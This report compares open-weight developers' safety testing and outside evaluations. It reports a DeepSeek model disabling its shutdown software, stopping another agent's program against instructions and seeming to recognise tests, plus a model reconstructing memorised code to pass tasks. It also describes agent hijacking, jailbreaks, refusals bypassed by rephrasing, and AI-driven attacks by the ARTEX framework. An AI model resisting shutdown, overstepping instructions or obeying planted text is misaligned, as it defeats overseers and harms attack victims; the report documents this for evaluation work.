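DeepSeek's new policy nevertheless counts licence terms among its safeguards. 程 reports that the licence and acceptable-use rules are supposed to cover the harms in all four risk areas. The MIT licence that DeepSeek used for R1 contains no such restrictions, so the company would need to add terms or choose another licence. The licence terms are one of the few parts of the policy that anyone can check on the day of a release. They may also become less voluntary, since China's standards body has begun drafting rules on how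 developers release open models, according to *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* in Homeland Security News Wire.

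## What Google, Mistral, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and Ai2 tested and published

DeepSeek's promise to publish a model card with every model will help outsiders only if the cards cover the right tests. Google's reports on Gemma, its family of open-weight models, have not always done so. In 2024 Google published results from hacking tests of Gemma 2. Two years later it released the far more capable Gemma 4 with a technical report that contains no results on hacking or on chemical and biological weapons.

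Mistral, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, also release open-weight models regularly. Microsoft's model family is called Phi, NVIDIA's Nemotron, IBM's Granite and Ai2's Olmo. These developers differ widely in what they check before a release and in what they let others check afterwards.

### Content safety and dangerous capability

A content-safety test measures how often a model's answers break its developer's rules. Testers ask the model for hate speech, sexual material or instructions for violence, and people or another model then grade the answers, counting a refusal as a success.

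A dangerous-capability test measures how much a model could help someone determined to cause harm. Testers want the best answer the model can produce, so refusals distort the result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, scored zero on the company's biology questions until OpenAI trained it to stop refusing.

The two kinds of test can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose testers send 100 requests for help with a dangerous pathogen to each of two models. Model A answers every one, but its advice is useless. Model B refuses 98 and gives expert advice on the other two. B does far better on content safety. But B is more dangerous once the weights are public, because someone could fine-tune away its refusals and get expert advice on all 100 requests, while A's advice would still be useless.

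Google's *Model Page* for Gemma 2 lists content safety separately from "large-scale harm", its heading for tests of dangerous capabilities such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

A content-safety test may cover weapons without measuring capability. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, includes a category for weapons of mass destruction in its safety ratings. Its *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* rates the model "Very Good" overall on French prompts. The rating is for the model combined with a filter that screens its answers, so it does not apply to a private copy without the filter.

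### Gemma: stronger models, fewer results

*Gemma 2* (2024) describes Google's tests of the model for four kinds of dangerous ability. Google used multiple-choice questions to test knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and concluded that the model had little such knowledge. It also gave the 27-billion-parameter version hacking puzzles. That version did significantly better than CodeGemma, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model, on the easier set, InterCode-CTF.

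Google also tested persuasion, in studies with human participants, and self-proliferation, a system's ability to copy itself to other machines and obtain resources without human help. Gemma 2 completed none of the ten self-proliferation challenges but reached 22 of 45 intermediate milestones. Google DeepMind had developed tests for hacking, persuasion and self-proliferation earlier that year and tried them on its hosted Gemini 1.0 models, according to *DeepMind*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

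Google may have underestimated Gemma 2's hacking ability. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports that simple prompting and design solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, compared with 29% in Google DeepMind's earlier work. Stronger models may explain part of the difference. Even so, the puzzles are at high-school level, and a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it.

Google repeated the weapons-knowledge questions for Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) again described the model's knowledge as low, without giving a score. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of hosted models, explains the reasoning behind such questions. An attacker needs the kind of knowledge they cover, along with much more, so a model that can't answer them is less likely to enable severe harm. A multiple-choice test can therefore help rule out severe risk from a model that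 scores poorly, but not from one that scores well.

Google released the first Gemma 4 models on 2 April 2026, according to WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Google Gemma 4?*. On 3 June it added a 12-billion-parameter version, which *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* (Lacombe and Martins, 2026) describes as small enough for a laptop. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) followed in July.

Gemma 4 scored much higher than Gemma 3. The largest model's score rose from 42.4% to 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 29.1% to 80.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Part of the gain comes from a new "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. That part is just as relevant to safety, because people who download Gemma 4 get the thinking mode too.

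Google's account of its safety testing became shorter. It lists five kinds of unwanted content:

- child sexual abuse material
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for real-world harm
- sexually explicit content
- hate speech
- harassment

Google reports "minimal policy violations" and major improvements over Gemma 3 in every category, but does not name the tests or give any safety scores. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, repeats these conclusions almost word for word. Both documents mention only internal safety teams, and neither reports testing the model with hostile fine-tuning.

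Google may have tested Gemma 4 for dangerous capabilities in private. It states that Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as the hosted Gemini models and that it followed its safety framework. For Gemini 2.5, those evaluations included CBRN tests by Google and outsiders. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 had not reached its danger threshold but that the model's technical knowledge could lower some barriers for attackers with few resources. Google did not publish a similar paragraph about Gemma 4, although it would have been easy to add and matters more for a model that Google cannot recall.

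Four months after the first Gemma 4 release, Meta published biology scores for the 31-billion-parameter version alongside those of Muse Glimmer. On virology troubleshooting, Gemma 4 scored slightly above the average that OpenAI had reported for human experts, though the two companies may have used different versions of the test. Google could therefore no longer clear the model on the grounds that it lacked knowledge, as it had with Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Harder tests were necessary, because these scores don't show whether Gemma 4 can help someone build a weapon.

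Google turned off its separate safety filters before testing, which is the right approach for weights that people will run without them. But the tested models still had their trained refusals, and an attacker does not have to remove those. Google also publishes the pre-trained versions of Gemma 4, which have not had the later training in which developers usually teach refusals. An attacker can train one of these to follow instructions. Google filtered the pre-training data for personal information, child abuse material and other unsafe content, but it does not mention removing knowledge about weapons.

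### How the six families compare

The table covers a recent release from each developer and includes some details from the older Phi-3. A dash means it is unclear whether the developer took that step.

| Model | Safety work described | Version tested | Outsiders involved | Safety figures | Main report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Content safety, with no weapons or hacking results | Without separate filters | None named | None | About three months after the first weights |
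| Mistral Large 4 | Refusals, and hacking tests by partners | Less moderation and stronger hacking skills, for partners | Security companies, vetted partners and state authorities | Refusal rates | – |
| Phi (Microsoft) | Rounds of red-teaming and retraining, for Phi-3 | – | – | Benchmark results, for Phi-3 | Same month as the weights, for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | Safety as part of training | – | – | Refusal scores, published by Thinking Machines | Same month as the weights |
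| Granite 4.0 (IBM) | Audit of IBM's management, and a bug bounty | With filters on, for the bounty | An auditor and invited security researchers | – | – |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Safety benchmarks | – | Anyone can inspect the data and code | A combined score | Same day as the weights |

#### Mistral

Mistral published refusal rates for Mistral Large 4, but not what its partners found when they tested the less restricted version.

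Mistral had disclosed little about the model's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades how open models are, found no datasheet and no real model card, only a page pointing to a company blog post. That assessment is slightly harsh, because Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512* describes the model's design, languages, hardware needs and licence. Those details help people run the model but not judge its risks. NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* (2025), a page for customers who want to run the same model, lists both the training data and the testing data as "undisclosed".

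Mistral may see safety as mainly its customers' job. In *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety*, ConductAtlas interprets the model card for another model, Mistral Medium 3.5, as making the organisations that deploy it primarily responsible for safety measures. ConductAtlas labels this an inference with medium confidence. This division makes sense for a bank deciding what its chatbot may discuss, but it does not work for weapons, because the person deploying the model may be the attacker.

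#### Microsoft

Microsoft described its "break-fix" cycle in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). The developers train the model on examples of safe answers, and a red team then looks for prompts that still produce harmful ones. The developers turn those failures into new training examples and repeat the process.

This is a sensible way to improve content safety because each round addresses weaknesses already found. However, it improves only refusals and does not reduce the knowledge stored in the model.

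For the later Phi-4, Microsoft's *Phi-4* mentions two kinds of training meant to ensure "robust safety measures", one using example answers and the other using pairs of better and worse answers. In March 2026 Microsoft added Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which can interpret images such as scientific charts, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026). Microsoft published the *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison et al., 2026) the same month, so early users did not have the long wait for a report that Gemma's users had.

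#### NVIDIA

NVIDIA released the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026, according to its model card (NVIDIA, 2026). The *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra Technical Report* lists safety as one of the areas covered by reinforcement learning, along with reasoning, coding and tool use.

In Thinking Machines' comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra resisted adversarial prompts about as well as Inkling, but that result doesn't measure what the model could do without its safety training.

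NVIDIA's cards also cover bias. On one card in its model catalogue, NVIDIA lists groups for which it checked that the model gives comparable results, including those defined by age, disability, religion and nationality. An employer that uses a model to screen job applicants needs such a test, but the test does not measure whether the model can help an attacker.

### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

In April 2024, Microsoft mistakenly published an untested model, WizardLM-2, despite having a good rule for testing. A team at its research laboratory in Asia had built the model by fine-tuning Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model from Mistral, and claimed that it was among the most powerful open models yet.

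Microsoft deleted the weights from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. On 16 April the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks whether a model produces abusive or offensive material. The team said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new process, according to Android Authority. It said it was completing the test quickly.

The missing step was mandatory at Microsoft. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) quotes a news report saying that Microsoft required approval from its Deployment Safety Board before anyone published a model. An employee said the board tested whether models would carry out harmful tasks, such as creating violent or disturbing content.

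By then it was too late to withdraw the model. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had downloaded it in the few hours it was online. They uploaded copies elsewhere, including to the sites from which Microsoft had removed it, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain*. The hosting company OctoAI had already begun offering the model to customers. It kept its version online as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and ran its own test, which it described in *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

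Microsoft's rule failed because the researchers could upload the weights without the board's approval. A technical lock would have been safer, such as a company account that cannot publish a model until the board approves it.

Releasing WizardLM-2 without toxicity testing probably added little danger. Anyone could already download Mixtral 8x22B and fine-tune it. Toxicity testing concerns offensive content more than catastrophic misuse, so passing the test would have shown little about whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

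### What IBM's certificate, signatures and bounty check

IBM has invited more outside scrutiny of Granite than Google describes for Gemma 4. That scrutiny covers how IBM runs its development process, whether a downloaded file is genuine and whether IBM's filters work. Businesses that use Granite need this information, but it doesn't show how much the model could help an attacker.

The certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for how organisations manage AI. Gauthier and Leist explain in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the standard covers policies, processes and safeguards, and that IBM earned the certificate for the management system behind its Granite language models. The external audit examined IBM's training, testing and data governance, according to StorageReview's *IBM Granite 4.0*. Schellman issued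 the certificate.

TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* misleadingly describes the models themselves as certified. The audit assessed IBM's management, not Granite's safety. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing risk and follows it, but the tests used in that procedure could still be too easy. Le Hors and Leist's *IBM's Open Source AI Security Baseline Framework* reports that the audit found no major non-conformities (serious departures from the standard), which is a good result for IBM's management.

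IBM also signs the Granite 4.0 weights cryptographically. In a typical signing system, the developer computes a short fingerprint of each file and signs it with a secret key. The user computes the fingerprint again and uses the developer's public key to check it against the signature. If someone has changed even one number in the file, the check fails.

A hospital can use IBM's signature to check that its copy of Granite came from IBM and hasn't been sabotaged. But signing doesn't stop an attacker from fine-tuning their own copy for harm, because they can ignore the failed check.

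The bug bounty is the closest of the three to a safety test. IBM offers up to $100,000 in payouts through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers. HackerOne invites selected researchers to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. They attack Granite in a setting that resembles a company's own systems, with protections switched on, such as Granite Guardian, a separate model that screens requests and answers.

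Google tested Gemma 4 without filters, while IBM pays people to defeat its model and filters together. IBM's test is more realistic for a business that will keep the filters on, but a bounty that finds nothing is weak evidence that a private copy without them is safe.

IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* reports that Granite beats similar models on core safety benchmarks. IBM has also published its Guardian models and a red-teaming framework called ARES, so customers can run some tests themselves.

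### What Ai2's data and code let others verify

Ai2 published Olmo 3, with models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on 20 November 2025. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) links to the models, a technical report and code. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a newsletter post by a member of the Olmo project, Ai2 also released the full training data, the training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

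With these materials, outsiders can answer questions that they would otherwise have to leave to the developer:

- Did the model learn from hazardous documents? Researchers can search the training data for them.
- Are the test scores right? Ai2 lets people inspect its evaluation code and data. This could prevent mismatches like the one in the government institutes' joint test of Llama 3.1 405B.
- When did the model acquire an ability? Researchers can run the same test on successive checkpoints and look at what the model was reading when its score rose.
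- Would removing certain data help? A well-equipped laboratory can retrain the model from an earlier checkpoint without that data and compare the results. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, only Moonshot can make that comparison.

NVIDIA makes some of this possible too, since it released several training datasets with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

Ai2 argues that open weights alone do not make a model truly open, and the comparison with Gemma 4 supports this. However, publishing data does not replace testing. Most of the checks above can happen only after release, too late for a bad result to prevent it, and they depend on someone having the time and computing power to do them. Openness also has a small drawback, because an attacker can see exactly which dangerous material a developer left out and therefore what to add.

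Ai2 published safety results. A comparison reproduced in The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* has a single row for safety, in which the five models scored between 63.6 and 82.7. Because each model has only one combined score, readers can't tell whether it lost points for offensive jokes or for advice about weapons.

### When a small model needs less testing

Google has defended lighter testing since its first Gemma report, *Gemma* (2024), which acknowledged that publishing the weights was irreversible and that the harms of open models were not yet well defined. The report promised safety measures "proportionate to the potential risks", an approach that Tse and colleagues also favour.

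The argument is reasonable, because a model much weaker than those already available adds little risk. Hostile fine-tuning and uplift studies are expensive, and requiring them for every release could drive out universities and non-profits while barely reducing the danger.

Developers can't tell which models are weak from their parameter counts. The smallest Gemma 4 model, which can run on a phone, scored 43.4% on the difficult questions in GPQA Diamond. That is slightly more than the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which had no thinking mode, scored a year earlier. A size limit set in 2025 would have exempted the new model despite its similar score.

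The argument holds best for Olmo 3 and Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which are smaller and less capable than the leading open models. It probably holds for Granite 4.0, which IBM promotes for its efficiency and governance. Even for these models, a developer should run the public question sets on biology, chemistry and hacking. A computer can mark the answers, and a surprisingly high score would show that the model needs a closer look.

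Google claimed that the largest version of Gemma 4 outperformed gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Large 3, according to HotHardware's *Google's Gemma 4 Open Models Target On-Device AI From Phones To GPUs*. OpenAI had thought gpt-oss-120b capable enough to justify testing it with hostile fine-tuning. If Google's claim is right, Gemma 4 warranted at least some published results on dangerous capabilities.

In June 2026, Gemma 4 31B ranked 43rd on Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Several open models ranked higher, so Google could reply that open models had moved on. But Gemma 4 scored 1,451, only 57 points below Claude Fable 5 in first place with 1,508. By the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer Claude's answer only about 58% of the time. Arena measures which answers people like, so Gemma 4 could be much further behind at hacking,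 but it isn't safe to describe it as "far below the frontier" without a test.

A general ranking can also miss abilities that a model gains from specialised training. In December 2026 Google DeepMind released CellGemma, a version of Gemma 4 that predicts how cells respond to drugs. *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the model beat its baseline on 32 different divisions of the test data. Nothing about CellGemma suggests that it is dangerous, but it shows that people can turn a middling general model into a specialist in one area of biology, which is a good reason to include some fine-tuning in the tests.

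The small-model defence fails for Nemotron 3 Ultra and Mistral Large 4. *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* reports that independent testers ranked Nemotron 3 Ultra first among US open-weight models, behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from China. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, and Mistral warned that attackers could misuse some of the model's abilities. NVIDIA and Mistral could still argue that their models add little to what stronger open models already make possible. To support that claim, they would have to publish their own models' scores on weapons and hacking tests after hostile fine-tuning, alongside scores for those stronger models.

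## What outside tests found after the weights were public

Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run tests whose results the developer left out of the model card. In 2025 and 2026, government institutes and private companies ran such tests on models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI. Unlike the three-institute exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, these tests covered hacking ability and safeguards. The testers found that DeepSeek's 2025 models were easy to manipulate and that a Z.AI model never refused to develop working attacks. By October 2026, hackers were using a DeepSeek model against real organisations.

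### DeepSeek's safeguards in 2025

Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania found that it blocked none of the harmful prompts in their tests, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek* (2025).

In September, CAISI published a broader comparison of DeepSeek's R1, the updated R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, but when testers used a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

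CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than the US frontier models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. In one test, R1 tried to send two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*.

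For an open-weight model, the hijacking result matters more than the jailbreak result. Criminals can remove R1-0528's refusals, so stronger refusals would mainly have stopped casual misuse. But a company that runs the model wants its agents to resist hijacking and has no reason to remove training that helps them do so. DeepSeek could therefore have given most users lasting protection by fixing the hijacking weakness before release.

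CAISI's method is open to several objections:

- It mostly compared open models with closed ones. The only US open-weight model was gpt-oss, and a direct comparison with it would show more about what open-weight developers can achieve.
- CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself, as TechRepublic notes, which left out the filters on DeepSeek's own service. This is the right test of a downloaded copy, but it may make the hosted product look less safe than it is.
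- Some of the benchmarks were private. This stops developers from training on the questions, but also stops outsiders from repeating the tests.
- The evaluation had a political purpose. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary AI".

The last objection is a good reason to run similar tests on Meta's and Google's open models. But it does not account for a gap as large as 94% to 8%, and DeepSeek itself, in its *Nature* paper, had also rated R1 relatively unsafe without additional controls.

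### Checking developers' claims about hacking

CAISI's next evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, helps show how gpt-oss ranked among open models at hacking, a question OpenAI's own tests had not settled. CAISI tested the ordinary versions of several models on the Cybench puzzles and on CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued software flaws.

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
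| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6% | 73.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7% | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss | 42.2% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 36.0% | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.7% | 16.7% |

R1-0528 was already public when OpenAI released gpt-oss, which beat it by six points on one test and 14 on the other. The release may therefore have advanced open models' hacking capabilities. The evidence is incomplete because CAISI's comparison omits the original Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were also available by then.

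CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than the developer's reported results suggested. The model roughly matched US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but on benchmarks CAISI had selected in advance, it roughly matched GPT-5, released eight months earlier. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

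The six-month difference shows how much a developer's choice of tests can change where its model appears to stand. This matters because DeepSeek's later release policy depends on comparing each new model with the frontier, though overstating a model's ability is less dangerous than understating it. CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro contain no hijacking or jailbreak results.

### Refusals that depend on how the user asks

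CAISI tested hijacking and safeguards again when it evaluated GLM-5.2, about three weeks after Z.AI released the model in June 2026. It compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. Z.AI had reported no results for hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found much better resistance to hijacking than CAISI had found in DeepSeek's models in 2025. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI's automated system, which searches for attacks tailored to each model, had more success, but GLM-5.2 still resisted it longer than the other open models did.

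CAISI sent 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them, even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when the user doesn't make a harmful purpose obvious.

GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how detailed its answers were, but not whether they were correct, so a detailed but wrong answer would still have counted against it.

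CAISI tested the US models with their developers' filters switched on and the open models with no filters. This reflects how people normally use each kind of model, but it means CAISI compared complete products with models alone. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so it describes the results as a lower bound on misuse.

Z.AI spent two weeks testing and hardening its next model, GLM-5.3, but the released version still helped with attacks. The security company Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios from CyScenarioBench, the test on which Meta's Muse Spark had scored zero. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026).

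Mistral had found that GLM-5.3 refused 87% of malicious cyber requests. Both results can be right if, like GLM-5.2, the model refuses requests that sound criminal but does the same work when it is described as a technical task. A developer that publishes only a refusal rate can easily miss this problem.

Irregular also found that some capability scores may partly reflect a model's memory of existing code. It planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which sometimes gave it an early clue. Memory may also have raised GLM-5.3's score on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in existing code. Closed models also reconstructed code from memory in Irregular's tests, so this does not show that Z.AI's comparison with them was unfair.

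### How long defenders have

UK AISI measured how long open-weight models take to match the hacking skills of the best closed models. For models released between January and September 2025, the delay was six to ten months. By July 2026 it was four to seven months, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

The shorter figure comes from 70 separate hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The longer figure comes from simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on these as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer of these tests and the networks had no active defenders.

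V4 Pro's safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who got past its occasional refusals by asking again a few times. At advertised prices, a long attempt on a network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, although V4 Pro did not get as far in the 32-step attack.

UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best closed models.

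It is uncertain whether the delay is still shrinking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The two sets of figures come from different tests, and the closed frontier had also jumped in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Open models can also trail closed ones on average but have already caught up on some tasks. The security company A Security tested models on web applications built for the test, each with 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Defenders therefore cannot count on several months' warning for every kind of attack. The test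 does not show that DeepSeek leads in hacking generally, because it ran the models inside A Security's own attack system and included no Anthropic model.

### A model that disables its own shutdown

In October 2026, Fangcun AI tested whether DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 would act against its user's instructions or evade human control. The company ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public interface, with no funding or special access from the developer.

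After being warned of imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task. If it had a strong tendency to keep itself running, one added sentence would probably not have made so much difference. Users of a private copy can add that sentence, but only if they know they need it. DeepSeek could have run this test before release and recommended the sentence in the model card.

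Fangcun warned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in normal use. The tests used DeepSeek's hosted service, so a downloaded copy might give different results if the service adds instructions or filters. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including one involving blackmail. Fangcun's chief executive, Xiaojian Li, told Global Times that the company wanted to highlight problems common to large models and had not identified any specific to DeepSeek.

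### Hackers using DeepSeek

The same month, CrowdStrike documented a large case of real misuse by Vapor Panda, its name for a hacking group with links to China. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. Its targets included foreign ministries, telecom providers, and US defence and semiconductor companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

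The group used ARTEX, an open-source framework that connects a language model to hacking tools. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator directed the work and stepped in at important decisions, while the AI agents planned the attacks and chose the commands.

CrowdStrike confirmed that the group broke into nine organisations and was active inside them. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) relays a figure of about 140 compromised targets, which includes cases in which CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. A CrowdStrike executive said that hackers working manually typically run up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could run more than 1,500.

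This is good evidence that capable attackers find DeepSeek useful and that AI agents let a small team attack many targets at once. It is much weaker evidence that publishing the weights caused additional harm, because the attackers may have used DeepSeek's hosted service rather than a downloaded copy. They could also have used another model. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that ARTEX's documentation suggests it works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

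The attackers used familiar techniques, and some victims had not fixed old weaknesses. In the attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent authentication keys from a 2022 copy of a staff directory. The organisation had probably never replaced those keys. A human hacker could have used them too, though perhaps not while attacking so many other organisations.

Charles Li, chief analyst at the Taiwanese security company TeamT5, said DeepSeek's model was fairly powerful and had very weak safeguards against hacking, while Western models took much more effort to bypass, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. This may help explain why attackers choose DeepSeek. TeamT5 also reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. The comparison doesn't show how much DeepSeek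 contributed to the increase, especially as TeamT5 could not always identify which model the groups used.

Hackers had also misused ChatGPT and Claude Code, so some of them would probably have used another model if DeepSeek had been unavailable. DeepSeek's added harm would then be only the attacks made possible by its lower price and easier misuse, and nobody has counted them. TeamT5 had found no attacks using the more powerful Kimi K3, which it believed was too expensive for hackers to run. A developer that tests only what its model can do may therefore misjudge how much criminals will use it.

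### What testing before release could have changed

DeepSeek and Z.AI could have found most of these weaknesses before publishing the weights, because hijacking, jailbreak and shutdown tests do not require real victims or months of public use. Further training on hijacking and shutdown could have protected most users, who would have no reason to undo it. GLM-5.2's results suggest that an open-weight model can resist at least the publicly known hijacking attacks.

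Testing helps prevent deliberate misuse only if the developer acts on the results in a way that attackers cannot easily reverse. More refusal training would not have been enough for GLM-5.3. Z.AI would have had to reduce the model's hacking ability or keep the weights private. Testing also achieves little if the developer does not fix the problem. Outsiders had publicised R1's weak refusals well before DeepSeek released R1-0528, four months after R1, but the new version still answered 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreak test.

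No test could have made the Greek organisation replace its old keys or stopped Vapor Panda from switching to another model. Developers also cannot test their models with every tool that attackers will later build. Google first saw ARTEX in late August 2026 while investigating break-ins, months after DeepSeek previewed V4. A developer could have built a similar framework for its own tests but could not have known how well ARTEX would work. ARTEX's creator withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies kept circulating.

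## Scorecards of developers' safety practices

Several organisations grade how carefully developers work, which outside tests of a model's behaviour don't measure. They rely mostly on what the companies publish, and the grades depend heavily on what each scorecard measures. In December 2025 DeepSeek came within three points of OpenAI on a transparency index scored out of 100. Seven months later it failed a safety index on which OpenAI received a C.

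### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, arrives at each grade in five steps:

1. It chooses companies by their place on the Arena leaderboard and their continued investment in leading models, and includes at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.
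2. It collects public evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities), governance and information sharing.
3. It sends each company a 35-question survey, which gives the company a chance to fill gaps in the public evidence. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.AI answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.
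4. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades in the areas they know. They grade against absolute standards rather than ranking the companies, but each expert decides how much weight an indicator deserves.
5. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six areas. An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth zero.

Pre-release testing has limited influence on the overall score. Most of the indicators that cover it, including dangerous-capability tests, uplift studies and access for outside testers, belong to risk assessment, which makes up a sixth of the score. A company that rose from zero to a C+ (2.3) in risk assessment would gain about 0.4 points overall.

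Letter grades can also make small differences look large. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C in this edition, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 points short of a C+.

Companies that publish nothing usually get a low grade. The evidence sheets mark biological and hacking tests as "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3, and all three developers received an F for risk assessment. Z.AI had published a hacking score for GLM-5 but also received an F, because it presented the score as a measure of performance and drew no conclusion about risk.

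An F of this kind means the experts found little to assess, but the company may still have tested in private. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, so a developer that exaggerates its testing could receive a better grade than one that tests without reporting it.

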